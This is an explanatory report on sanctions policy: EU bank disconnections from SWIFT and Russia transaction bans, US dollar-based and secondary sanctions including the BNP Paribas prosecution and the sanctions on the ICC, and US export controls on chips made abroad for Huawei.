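In July 2025, the EU also replaced the messaging ban with a transaction ban through Regulation 2025/1494. EU companies may no longer do any business with a listed bank, apart from narrow exceptions such as humanitarian payments. European banks could previously fax payment orders to Rosselkhozbank lawfully, but the new ban prohibits this too. It also still requires SWIFT to disconnect the bank.

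Unlike a messaging ban, an asset freeze immobilises whatever the bank owns in the EU and forbids Europeans to make money available to it. It does not cover a payment between a Russian bank and, say, a Turkish one if they settle in lira and no European firm takes part. The messaging ban can still stop the payment instruction, which normally travels over SWIFT. This is why the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) describes the transaction ban as going beyond an ordinary listing. In that package the EU froze the assets of 94 banks and large financial institutions, and put 33 Russian banks under the transaction ban.

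The EU also targeted banks outside Russia that used SPFS, the messaging system run by Russia's central bank. In June 2024 it banned EU companies operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. In April 2026 it extended its transaction ban to four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, which it said had connected to SPFS or seriously undermined the sanctions (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). In July it added a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS. It also added two Indian branches of Russian banks and a Mongolian bank, accusing all three of circumvention (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia*).

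The Commission maintains that none of this is extraterritorial because the orders bind only European companies, which is formally correct. But a bank in Bishkek or Vientiane learns that it may lose every European correspondent bank if it uses SPFS, which is the same kind of threat as an American secondary sanction. The threat can work. In July 2026 the EU released an Azerbaijani bank from the ban, saying that the reasons for listing it had been dealt with.

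The EU is still expanding its bank sanctions. On 16 November 2026 it froze the assets of nearly 50 more Russian banks and financial institutions, Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026) reported, and the EU's diplomatic service announced that sanctions now covered nearly all the major ones. A week later the Commission proposed removing another 60 banks from SWIFT. Approval can take weeks, and member governments may change the proposal, according to ABC News' *EU proposes sweeping new Russia sanctions targeting banks, crypto and sports events* (2026).

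### What happened to the payments

The best measurements come from TARGET2, the system euro-area banks used to settle large payments with one another until March 2023. It handled about 350,000 payments a day. Drott and colleagues, two of whom worked at Germany's central bank, used confidential records showing the daily sums entering and leaving each Russian bank's account. Russian banks could not join TARGET2 directly, but a European correspondent could settle payments for them, so the data include them as senders and recipients.

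The study compares each sanctioned bank with its own earlier record and with unsanctioned Russian banks on the same day. In the statistical model, a bank's expected flow on a given day is

exp(β × sanction + bank effect + day effect)

where "sanction" equals one once a measure applies to the bank and zero before. The bank effect allows for the fact that VTB always moved more money than Novikombank. The day effect absorbs whatever hit all Russian payments at once, such as the invasion itself. What remains is β, and e raised to the power β gives the share of the flow that survived. For the 2022 sanctions taken together, β for incoming payments was −2.466, which leaves 8.5%, a fall of about 92%. Outgoing payments fell by about as much.

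The authors then estimated the effect of each type of measure separately. Of every €1 million that a bank would otherwise have received, about €115,000 still arrived under a capital-market ban, €7,700 under an asset freeze and €44 under exclusion from SWIFT. They conclude that exclusion had the largest effect. The figures support this, but an asset freeze also cut a bank's euro receipts by 99.2%, which left it hardly better off than a bank excluded from SWIFT.

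The ranking is also less stable than the headline result. In an analysis of payments between pairs of accounts, exclusion from SWIFT cut outgoing payments by 99.5% and a freeze cut them by 99.6%, but the capital-market bans no longer had a measurable effect, and neither did the 2022 sanctions as a whole. Two newer methods, designed for sanctions that arrive in stages, again put the overall fall in outgoing payments above 90%. They put the fall in incoming payments at 72% and 51%, though the second figure could be due to chance. In every version that separates the measures, euro payments nearly stopped for banks that were frozen or cut off from SWIFT.

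Payments to and from the banks on the SWIFT list fell by about 99% between the announcement of the ban and the day it took effect. SWIFT was still carrying their messages during that time, but European banks had stopped dealing with the listed banks, either because they expected the ban or because other sanctions already gave them reason to.

### Why the SWIFT ban is hard to isolate

All seven banks were already on Western asset-freeze lists when the EU disconnected them from SWIFT (US Trade Monitor, *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network*, 2022). The EU had frozen the assets of VEB, Promsvyazbank and Bank Rossiya on 23 February, but it did not freeze those of the other four, including VTB, until 8 April, nearly four weeks after disconnecting them. American or British freezes already applied to those four banks in the meantime, but the model of Drott and colleagues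 has variables only for EU measures. Any payment that a bank in Frankfurt refused because it feared the US Treasury therefore counts in their results as an effect of the SWIFT ban.

The three banks disconnected in June 2022 provide a somewhat cleaner test. The EU froze Sberbank's assets five weeks after the disconnection and Credit Bank of Moscow's after six months, but by March 2023 it had still not frozen Rosselkhozbank's. A separate estimate for Rosselkhozbank would come closest to showing the effect of losing SWIFT alone, although the bank is not typical because it lends to farms and finances grain exports.

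Trade figures are even harder to interpret. If a German firm was selling machine tools to a Moscow factory that banked with VTB, new export controls might have forbidden the sale by the middle of March 2022. Otherwise, the firm's own bank might have refused the money because of the American freeze on VTB, or the haulier might have declined the job. Even without those obstacles, VTB could no longer send the payment message through SWIFT. The trade figures would show the same lost sale in each case, and restoring VTB's SWIFT connection would probably not have brought it back. The freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves, imposed at around the same time, also disrupted the rouble and everything priced in it.

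The Commission reports that EU exports to Russia were 66% lower in 2025 than in 2021, and imports 83% lower. These declines are very weak evidence of what the SWIFT disconnections achieved, because the EU had banned much of that trade outright.

There are better signs that payments moved elsewhere. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2024) studied cross-border payments to entities that came under sanctions in the weeks after the invasion. These payments fell sharply but not to zero, the effect of the oil and gas exemptions was clearly visible in the data, and some payments seem to have shifted to other channels. In the euro data, Drott and colleagues found that Russian banks not under EU sanctions fared about as well as banks in Armenia, Georgia or Kazakhstan. Compared with Chinese banks, though, their payments fell by half or slightly more. That could reflect a shift in euro trade towards China or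 a poor year for Russian business with Europe.

TARGET2 records only euro payments, so if a Russian importer switched to yuan and sent the instruction through China's own payment system, the data would show only the loss. The paper acknowledges this and does not rule out evasion. It also considers international payments to have become expensive and complex for the banks affected, but it measured payment volume, not fees or waiting times. A company that banked with VTB, for example, would have had to open an account at a smaller bank, persuade a foreign supplier's bank to accept an unfamiliar name, and do both again if the EU listed the new bank as well. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* describes Russian banks as "desperately seeking" channels through other countries, and some foreign banks as glad of the business.

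### How the Russian case differed from Iran's

In 2012 the EU barred SWIFT from serving Iranian banks whose assets it had frozen, but for Russia it kept separate lists for disconnections and asset freezes. Rosselkhozbank could be cut off from SWIFT without having its European assets frozen, and in February 2023 the EU froze the assets of Rosbank and Tinkoff Bank without disconnecting either. Separate lists let governments choose which banks to disconnect, but they also had to negotiate over each one. SWIFT was also on firmer legal ground this time, because a binding regulation was in place before it had to act.

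The EU initially cut off a far smaller share of Russia's banks than Iran had lost. Iran had lost as many as 30 of its roughly 44 connected institutions at once. Russia had more than 300 banks in 2022, and the EU cut off seven, about 2%. That percentage understates the effect, since VTB was the country's second-largest bank and Sberbank was cut off in June. Still, a Russian company whose bank was disconnected could easily switch to one with a SWIFT connection, while an Iranian company had few alternatives. The EU did not disconnect Russia's central bank from SWIFT.

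Exemptions explain most of that difference. The EU had no Iranian oil payments left to protect, but it was still paying for Russian energy, so it left the banks that handled those payments connected. Later exceptions were minor by comparison. In July 2026, for instance, the EU let its citizens withdraw their own money from newly listed banks, so that the banks would have no excuse to keep it.

Europe decided much faster against Russia than against Iran, but took far longer to finish. The ban on Russian banks took effect 16 days after the invasion, while SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks 47 days after the pressure group's letter. But Russian banks had eleven days between the EU's decision and the cut-off, compared with two for Iranian banks. Most of Iran's banks lost access in a single weekend. The EU took more than four years to extend the ban to a hundred banks in Russia, which gave smaller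 lenders time to take over the larger ones' customers.

### Mostly a symbol, or lasting damage?

Those who regard the disconnection as mostly symbolic have a good case for March 2022. American and British freezes already blocked the seven banks from dollars and pounds, and the EU's freeze soon did the same for euros, so losing SWIFT made little further difference to payments in those currencies. Europe also spared the payments that mattered most to the Kremlin. Russia's economy has not collapsed as predicted. It shrank by 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026, but a Commission press release still cites a forecast of 1.3% growth for the year. In the same release, the Commission says that sanctions have "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system". That is hard to square with its proposal, four months later, to disconnect 60 more banks, which must still have had working connections.

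The evidence for lasting damage is strongest for individual banks. Russia demanded that Rosselkhozbank be reconnected to SWIFT as a condition for keeping the Black Sea grain agreement alive, and let the agreement lapse in July 2023 when this demand was not met. It made the same demand in March 2025 in talks about a truce at sea. This suggests that other ways of sending payment messages, such as fax, were not an adequate replacement. Rosselkhozbank was also the only major lender that had lost SWIFT access without an EU asset freeze, so Russia's demand is better evidence about the effect of losing SWIFT messaging than anything in the trade statistics.

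Overall, the disconnections did more to reroute Russian payments than to stop them. Companies kept paying foreign suppliers through smaller banks, other currencies and intermediaries abroad, at a higher cost that the payment studies do not measure. The disconnections may matter more now than they did in 2022. Russia traded heavily with Europe then, and an EU asset freeze was enough to stop a European payment. Much more of its trade now runs through countries such as Turkey, India and China, where EU freezes do not apply, and SWIFT is the only part of those payments that European law still controls.

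## How do dollar sanctions reach people outside the United States?

A Turkish bank that settles a Russian payment in lira can usually disregard EU sanctions, which bind European companies, but it is much more careful about American sanctions. Most of its dollar payments pass through New York, where American law applies to them. The US government can also take away the bank's New York account to punish it for payments that had no connection to the United States.

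### The statute behind the sanctions

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress passed it in 1977 to rein in presidents, who had been relying on a First World War statute and a state of emergency that had lasted more than 40 years (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congressional Research Service, 2024).

Under the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", wholly or largely from abroad, to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Each new threat requires a new declaration. After declaring an emergency, the president may prohibit any bank payment, and block any property, in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Both powers extend only to persons and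 property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

An executive order describes the kind of person the government may sanction, and officials choose whom to list. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, publishes the names on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Any American bank or company holding a listed party's property must freeze it. The owner keeps legal title, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked.

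None of this explains how a bank in Paris or Istanbul can break American law, since neither bank is an American person.

### The step that brings in American law

In 2006, the United States had an embargo on Sudan that prohibited the export of services there, including the processing of dollar payments. If the Istanbul firm had paid its $1 million for machine parts to a supplier in Khartoum that year, Turkish law would have governed the firm's instruction to its bank and the bank's decision to act on it. American law would have applied once the New York correspondent reduced the Istanbul bank's balance and passed the money on, because a bank on American soil would then have been performing a service for someone in Sudan.

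The United States therefore has jurisdiction because the New York bank handled the payment, not because the payment was in dollars. If the buyer and the supplier had both held dollar accounts at the same Turkish bank, that bank could have moved the $1 million between their accounts without involving an American bank.

In the Khartoum example, the New York bank may not have known the money was for Sudan. The law reaches the bank that sent the instruction by making it illegal to "cause a violation". Congress added those words in October 2007, according to the notes to the United States Code's *Penalties* (2023). Until then, the section had covered only those who violated an order or tried to.

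The same amendment raised the maximum civil penalty from $50,000 to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $10 million payment, the maximum rose from $50,000 to $20 million. The new civil penalties also applied to pending cases and any the government opened later, so they could reach payments made before 2007. A person who breaks the law wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

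### BNP Paribas

BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank, received the largest penalty under these rules. The agreed facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A.* (2014) describe how its Geneva subsidiary became the main link between Sudan and the dollar. In 1997, shortly after the American embargo began, a bank owned by the Sudanese government made BNP Geneva its only correspondent in Europe and told Sudan's major commercial banks to use it too. By 2006 the subsidiary's letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay an exporter once goods have shipped) covered about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90% of these letters of credit were in dollars.

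American banks run software that searches incoming payment messages for the names of embargoed countries and listed parties. BNP avoided it by leaving the names out. Until 2004 its written policy told staff: "Do not list in any case the name of Sudanese entities" on messages to American banks. It also used cover payments, in which one message tells the recipient's bank about the customer's payment and a separate message moves the money between banks. The second message, which was the only one New York saw, did not have to name the customer. (SWIFT later changed the second message so that it carries the customer's details.)

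BNP Geneva's second method used what its staff called satellite banks, which were banks outside both Sudan and the United States that held accounts in Geneva. A Sudanese bank that wanted to send dollars abroad first transferred them to a satellite bank's account, entirely on BNP Geneva's books. The satellite bank then paid the final recipient through New York in its own name, often a day or two later so that nobody would match the two transfers. Only the second transfer entered the United States, and nothing in it showed a link to Sudan.

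Some of BNP's staff apparently thought they had found a legal way around the embargo. In September 2004 American regulators made the bank promise to improve controls at its New York branch. Executives in Geneva responded by sending the Sudanese payments through an American bank that BNP did not own. An American law firm had advised that the sanctions covered every dollar payment cleared in the United States, but that BNP should escape penalties if none of its American offices took part. The firm withdrew that reassurance in 2006, and a second firm warned that removing names from payment messages could be a crime. In July 2006 BNP acknowledged in a new policy that foreign banks must take American sanctions into account when they process dollars, but it kept handling Sudanese payments for almost another year.

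According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, BNP moved about $6.4 billion for Sudanese parties between July 2006 and June 2007. It moved another $1.74 billion for Cuban parties up to early 2010 and more than $650 million for parties tied to Iran, some of it as late as 2012. In one example prosecutors singled out, from December 2006, BNP's Geneva subsidiary "caused" an unaffiliated New York bank to process a transfer of about $10 million by hiding the Sudanese party.

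BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to break both IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act, which still governs the Cuban embargo. The court ordered the bank to forfeit $8,833,600,000, the full amount it had moved illegally. It also fined the bank $140 million, twice the roughly $70 million that prosecutors calculated it had gained. The total penalty of $8.97 billion was about 128 times that gain. Up to $4.99 billion of the forfeiture went to the Federal Reserve, New York State's financial regulator and the Manhattan district attorney.

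New York's regulator also suspended part of BNP Paribas's dollar clearing for all of 2015. Banker & Tradesman's *U.S. Imposes Record Fine on BNP in Sanctions Warning to Banks* lists the affected business lines, including oil and gas finance in Geneva, Paris and Singapore and trade finance in Milan. Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* reported that, for two years, BNP also could not clear dollars in New York or London for unaffiliated banks.

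BNP kept its customers' payments moving during the suspension by hiring another bank to clear them, and its finance director reported no great alarm among clients. But the regulator had offered the suspension as one of the conditions for letting BNP keep its New York licence, and people close to the talks thought that losing the licence would have put the bank out of business. A bank in that position can hardly risk fighting the charges. BNP settled, so no court had to decide whether it was right to think in 2004 that the sanctions did not apply to a foreign bank using another bank's New York office.

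OFAC later applied the idea of causing a violation to a company that was not a bank. CSE TransTel, an engineering contractor in Singapore, held a dollar account at a bank there and used it to pay suppliers for work on Iranian projects. This case also ended in a settlement. In OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2017), the company agreed to pay $12,027,066 for 104 transfers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies* (2017) describes TransTel as apparently the first foreign company outside finance to pay a penalty for causing a violation through dollar payments. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction* that OFAC had not alleged that any American citizens or goods were involved. TransTel's payments had caused its bank in Singapore to use an American bank's services.

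### From stopping payments to threatening accounts

Until 2008, foreign banks could lawfully clear many Iranian payments through New York. The sanctions on Iran let an American bank transfer dollars between two banks that were neither American nor Iranian. Bankers called this the U-turn because the money entered the United States and left again. For example, a refinery's bank in Paris could pay for Iranian oil by sending dollars through New York to a bank in London where Iran kept its money.

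The U-turn exemption probably explains why New York's regulator accused BNP of disguising more than $190 billion in transactions, over 20 times the sum in the federal case. About $160 billion was for Iranian customers, according to the lawyers' site Export Law Blog. Much of that business would have qualified for the exemption if BNP had left the names in. The state could still punish the concealment because falsifying business records is a crime in New York.

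The Treasury ended the U-turn exemption in November 2008, which cut Iran off from dollar clearing. Iran could still sell oil for euros, yen or dirhams through banks with no American involvement, and those banks did not cause a sanctions violation in New York.

Congress targeted those payments with the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of July 2010. The act lets the Treasury bar American banks from keeping a correspondent account for any foreign bank that knowingly handles significant business, in any currency, for Iran's Revolutionary Guards or for listed Iranian banks. A bank in Dubai that makes such a payment in dirhams has broken no American law and owes no fine, but it can lose its New York account.

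A second law, which President Obama signed on December 31, 2011, extended the threat to foreign banks dealing with Iran's central bank. That bank collected the country's oil revenue. Foreign banks were exempt if their country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian crude, and American officials reviewed the reductions every 180 days. Under a third law, from August 2012, the money for the remaining oil had to stay in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend it only on local goods or humanitarian supplies. An Indian refinery could keep paying for Iranian crude, but the rupees piled up in India.

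President Biden applied the same method to Russia on 22 December 2023 with Executive Order 14114. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation’s Harmful Activities* (2023), lets the Treasury act against a foreign financial institution that has handled a significant transaction for Russia's military-industrial base. The Treasury can forbid or restrict the institution's correspondent accounts, or freeze all its property under American control. Financial institutions include insurers, commodity exchanges and dealers in precious metals, but not the World Bank and similar bodies. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the order can apply to conduct entirely outside the United States that involves no American person or bank.

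The Iran law of 2010 applied to banks that acted knowingly, but the Russia order covers banks that handled a targeted transaction "knowingly or unknowingly", as the law firm Akin Gump observes in *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). A bank in Shenzhen that finances a shipment of machine tools to a Moscow wholesaler can lose its American account if the tools end up in an arms factory, even if the wholesaler lied. The bank therefore has a reason to ask where the tools are going or to stop serving the wholesaler, which is cheaper.

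### How banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf reacted

The Treasury first used the 2010 Iran law in July 2012, against Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and Bank of Kunlun, a small lender controlled by China's state oil company. Elaf cut back its Iranian business and regained access to the American banking system the following year. Kunlun had little business with the United States to protect, so it carried on and became the main bank for China's trade with Iran. The threat works on a bank that needs its New York account, but a government willing to give up one small bank's access can use that bank for the business others refuse.

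Banks reacted to the Russia order before the Treasury had punished anyone under it. In February 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional lender that many Chinese exporters to Russia relied on, told customers it was ending its Russian business. Reuters reported the next month that two large banks in the United Arab Emirates had suspended some accounts linked to trade in Russian goods, and that payments for Russian oil were running late. Turkish banks also became stricter, and Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16% in the year to March, their first annual decline since mid-2022.

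The trade figures fit the bankers' accounts but don't establish the cause by themselves, since Russian demand and the rouble were changing too. The fall in Chinese exports to Russia was also temporary, and the total for 2024 was about $115 billion, some 4% more than in 2023. Traders found smaller banks and middlemen, as they had after the SWIFT disconnections. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the order to cover dealings with nearly everyone on its main Russian sanctions list, including Sberbank and VTB. It appears to have first used the order against a foreign bank in January 2025, when it sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, so for the first year banks turned business away because of the warning alone.

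### From hostage-takers to judges

President Carter was the first to use IEEPA, in November 1979, after Iranian students took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. That emergency is still in force. Casey and colleagues count 77 emergencies declared under the act by 1 September 2025, of which 46 were still in force. Twenty months earlier, the figures were 69 and 39.

Early sanctions targeted foreign states and their governments. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush used IEEPA to sanction terrorists and their financiers anywhere in the world, and in 2005 he did the same to people who helped spread weapons of mass destruction. President Obama added malicious hackers in 2015. A December 2017 order, based on a law named after the Russian tax adviser Sergei Magnitsky, allowed sanctions on people of any nationality for serious human rights abuse or corruption.

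Human rights were already a reason for sanctions on particular countries before 2017. President Clinton's 1997 order on Sudan cited slavery and the denial of religious freedom alongside support for terrorism, and President Bush's 2006 order cited the conflict in Darfur. From 2017, a president no longer needed to declare an emergency about a particular country before sanctioning a corrupt minister or an abusive police chief there.

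The United States has sanctioned more parties as it has used sanctions for more purposes. The Treasury had 912 listed parties in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021, according to its October 2021 sanctions review. The war in Ukraine then sped up the listings, and OFAC added more than 3,000 names in 2024.

In 2025 the United States sanctioned sitting judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, to which nearly all of America's European allies belong. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. The United States and Israel are not members, but the court's investigations have involved both countries. The first Trump administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. In November 2024 the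 court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in February 2025 President Trump signed a new sanctions order under IEEPA.

The United States sanctioned the current prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) first, then four of its judges in June 2025. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). By then the sanctions list included thirteen of the court's judges and prosecutors. On 9 October 2026 the Treasury added the court itself, and the court called this an unprecedented attempt to obstruct justice. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability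 to operate".

On the same day, the Treasury issued four general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone may use without applying. They cover the court's own transactions, its telecommunications and business software, its pension payments and the people it detains, according to the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. The licence that keeps the court running lasts 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this period gives the court's 125 member states time to make progress on American concerns. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, called it a six-month ultimatum, which seems right. American businesses have the same six months to end their ties with the court, according to Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*.

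The International Criminal Court is in the Netherlands and has little need of dollars, but US sanctions could still reach its banks. The 2025 order allows the US government to list any foreigner who provides services or material support to a listed party, so a Dutch bank that handles the court's euros could itself be listed once the temporary licence expires. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reported that three of the judges are suing the US government to overturn both their own listings and the order behind them.

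### Why banks refuse payments that the law allows

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States put on its sanctions list in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a French hotel. American companies had to do this, but he added that some banks outside the United States also drop people on the list, though their own countries' laws do not require it. Lawyers call this overcompliance, which means refusing business that the sanctions permit because it is too close to business they forbid.

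It can be sensible for a bank to turn away a payment for medicine to Iran. Suppose the bank would earn $1,000 for handling the payment, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the buyer is a front for a listed party and the bank is fined $10 million. The expected penalty is $1,000, which cancels the fee even before the cost of checking the documents. BNP's penalty was for deliberate concealment, and a bank that made an honest mistake would pay far less. But a compliance officer who approves the payment may have to explain the decision to an American regulator years later, and risks nothing by refusing it.

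American sanctions can keep medical supplies from patients abroad, even when those supplies are exempt. Human Rights Watch, in *Maximum Pressure* (2019), concluded that the exemptions for humanitarian goods had failed to overcome the reluctance of companies and banks to deal with Iran. One example was the supply of dressings for children with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister at a light touch. The Swedish manufacturer wrote to an Iranian charity that because of American sanctions it would do no business with Iran, even under the exceptions. Other shortages are harder to attribute to sanctions, because Iran's currency had collapsed and its government managed medical imports badly.

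The US Treasury responds to such evidence by saying that it does not sanction food or medicine. IEEPA exempts donations of food, clothing and medicine meant to relieve suffering, but it does not exempt sales, and most countries buy their medicine. A president can also override the exemption by finding that the donations would seriously impair his response to the emergency. Executive Order 14114 contains such a finding for the banks it blocks. Sales therefore depend on other laws and on general licences, which allow most exports of food, medicine and basic medical devices to Iran. In December 2022, after a UN Security Council resolution on humanitarian aid, the Treasury added similar licences for aid groups and for food and medicine across many of its sanctions programmes.

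These licences remove the legal obstacle and help aid agencies that already have a willing bank, but other banks can still refuse the business. The Treasury came closest to solving this problem with a payment channel it set up with Switzerland in early 2020. Exporters gave detailed information about their Iranian customers, and in return their banks received written assurances. A trial transaction paid for €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs, but few deals followed.

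Overcompliance also makes sanctions hard to undo. In May 2016, four months after the nuclear deal brought Iran sanctions relief, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them they were free to do legitimate business in Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, had previously run the Treasury's campaign to persuade those banks to leave Iran. He answered in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing business there, since the American government was asking foreign banks to do business that it still forbade to American banks.

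## How did US export controls come to cover chips made abroad?

HSBC, which refused to return to Iran in 2016, was also involved in the case that led the United States to extend its pressure from dollar payments to computer chips. In January 2019 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had lied to its banks about a company it controlled in Iran. One of those banks, widely identified as HSBC, had cleared more than $100 million of that company's payments through the United States. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In May 2019 the Commerce Department cited the charges when it added Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence.

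The listing cut Huawei off from many American suppliers, but the company kept getting its best chips from Taiwan. Within fifteen months, the Commerce Department rewrote its rules so that a Taiwanese factory needed an American licence to sell Huawei a chip.

### What a product contains, and what made it

A product made outside the United States can fall under American export controls because of its contents. Under the de minimis rule, an exporter adds up the value of the American parts and software in the product that would themselves need a licence for the destination, and divides it by the product's price. The product comes under American control if this share exceeds 25% for most countries, including China, or 10% for embargoed countries such as Iran. A $200,000 Japanese machine with $30,000 of controlled American components (15%) could go to China without an American licence, but not to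 Iran. For a few sensitive goods, any controlled American content is enough.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, even if the goods contain nothing American. The Commerce Department introduced it in 1959. Without such a rule, a foreign company could lawfully obtain American technical data, use them to make goods that the United States refused to sell to the Soviet bloc, and ship the goods there itself. CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their embargo, restricted much of the same trade. For decades, as Dallas explains in *Rethinking Export Controls*, the FDPR applied only to foreign goods that were on an international list of national-security items and were made directly from American technology controlled for the same reason.

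Every version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) has three tests: what the manufacturer used to make the item, what the item is, and who will receive it or where it is going. An item must meet all three to come under American control.

Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List designs a phone chip and orders it from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs) in Taiwan. The chip has no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not apply. But the foundry etches and inspects its silicon wafers on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all Californian companies. Under the modern versions of the FDPR, one American machine that is essential to production is enough to meet the first test, even if the rest of the line is Dutch and Japanese.

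Under the Cold War version, the chip would have failed the second test because an ordinary phone chip is not a national-security item, and the foundry could have shipped it freely. Some later versions cover any item, so the chip passes. The third test is whether the customer's entry in the Entity List has a footnote that applies the FDPR to that company. Most entries do not, and a foundry can still send phone chips to those companies. If the entry has the footnote, the foundry must apply for a US licence, even though the seller is Taiwanese, the buyer is Chinese and the chip never enters the United States.

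### Two rules for one company

When Commerce listed Huawei, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, concluded that its chips fell below the 25% threshold and kept supplying Huawei. It made the processors that HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, developed for phones and network equipment. Huawei was reportedly TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple.

On 15 May 2020 Commerce wrote a version of the FDPR for Huawei alone. It covered chips that Huawei or its listed affiliates designed and foreign factories made with American tools or software. The department said Huawei had been undermining the Entity List by commissioning chips from foreign factories that used American equipment. It gave foundries 120 days to deliver chips already in production. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and announced that it would ship nothing to the company after 14 September.

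The May rule depended on who had designed the chip. Huawei could still buy a standard phone processor from MediaTek, another Taiwanese company, because MediaTek had designed it. On 17 August 2020 Commerce dropped the design condition. The rule now covered any item made with the relevant American technology or tools if Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the user, or if the item would go into something Huawei made. A $1 power chip for a factory assembling Huawei phones needed a licence, as the phone's main processor did.

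### How control of tools became control of factories

The United States had only about 12% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2020, according to the American industry association, and TSMC made Huawei's chips outside American territory. But TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, spare parts and design software. If it had ignored the rule, Commerce could have fined it or put it on the Entity List. Its position resembled that of the Istanbul bank with a New York account. TSMC gave up Huawei, a large customer, to keep the American supplies it needed to serve all its other customers.

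In their 2024 article *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, the political scientists Guillaume Beaumier and Madison Cartwright argue that a state can use its strong position in one network to gain power in another where it is weaker. This extends Farrell and Newman's theory, in which a state needs authority over the hub it wants to use. Washington had no direct authority over Taiwan's foundries but did have authority over suppliers they could not replace.

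Withholding chipmaking tools puts pressure on a company more slowly than cutting it off from a payment network. A New York correspondent bank can stop a payment at once, but an etching machine already in Taiwan would keep running after a US export ban until it needed parts or service. A ban therefore threatened TSMC's future factories more than its output the following week.

Dallas doubts that a large American market share reliably gives this kind of power. He argues that controlling an input works only if the supply chain is linear and the target needs the final product to reach its goal. If firms can redesign the product or get the same result another way, the United States may be relying on a "mirage" chokepoint. His conditions held for Huawei's phones in 2020, because no foundry could make a leading phone chip without American tools. They hold less well for AI, because a company that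 cannot buy the best chips can link together a larger number of weaker ones, as Huawei now does with its own.

### What Huawei lost, and what it recovered

Huawei stockpiled chips before the September 2020 deadline, so most of the damage appeared a year later. The company reported revenue of 891 billion yuan in 2020 and 637 billion in 2021, a fall of 29%. Its phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021, according to industry estimates. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because the brand could not get parts while Huawei owned it. Huawei's business with telecoms operators depended less on the newest chips, and revenue from it fell by only about 7% in 2021.

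Commerce also allowed much of the trade to continue. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents released by a congressional committee. That is the maximum the suppliers could sell under those licences, and companies do not always use a licence in full. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, supplied Huawei with phone chips for the older 4G networks until Commerce revoked its licence in 2024.

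Huawei returned to high-end phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. The phone's main chip came from SMIC, China's largest foundry, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020 but still had foreign machines, including American ones. SMIC used a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used for Huawei's best chip of 2020. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, about 3% below its 2020 peak, helped by newer businesses such as car technology. The controls severely damaged Huawei's phone business for about three years and gave Huawei and SMIC a strong reason to develop chips together.

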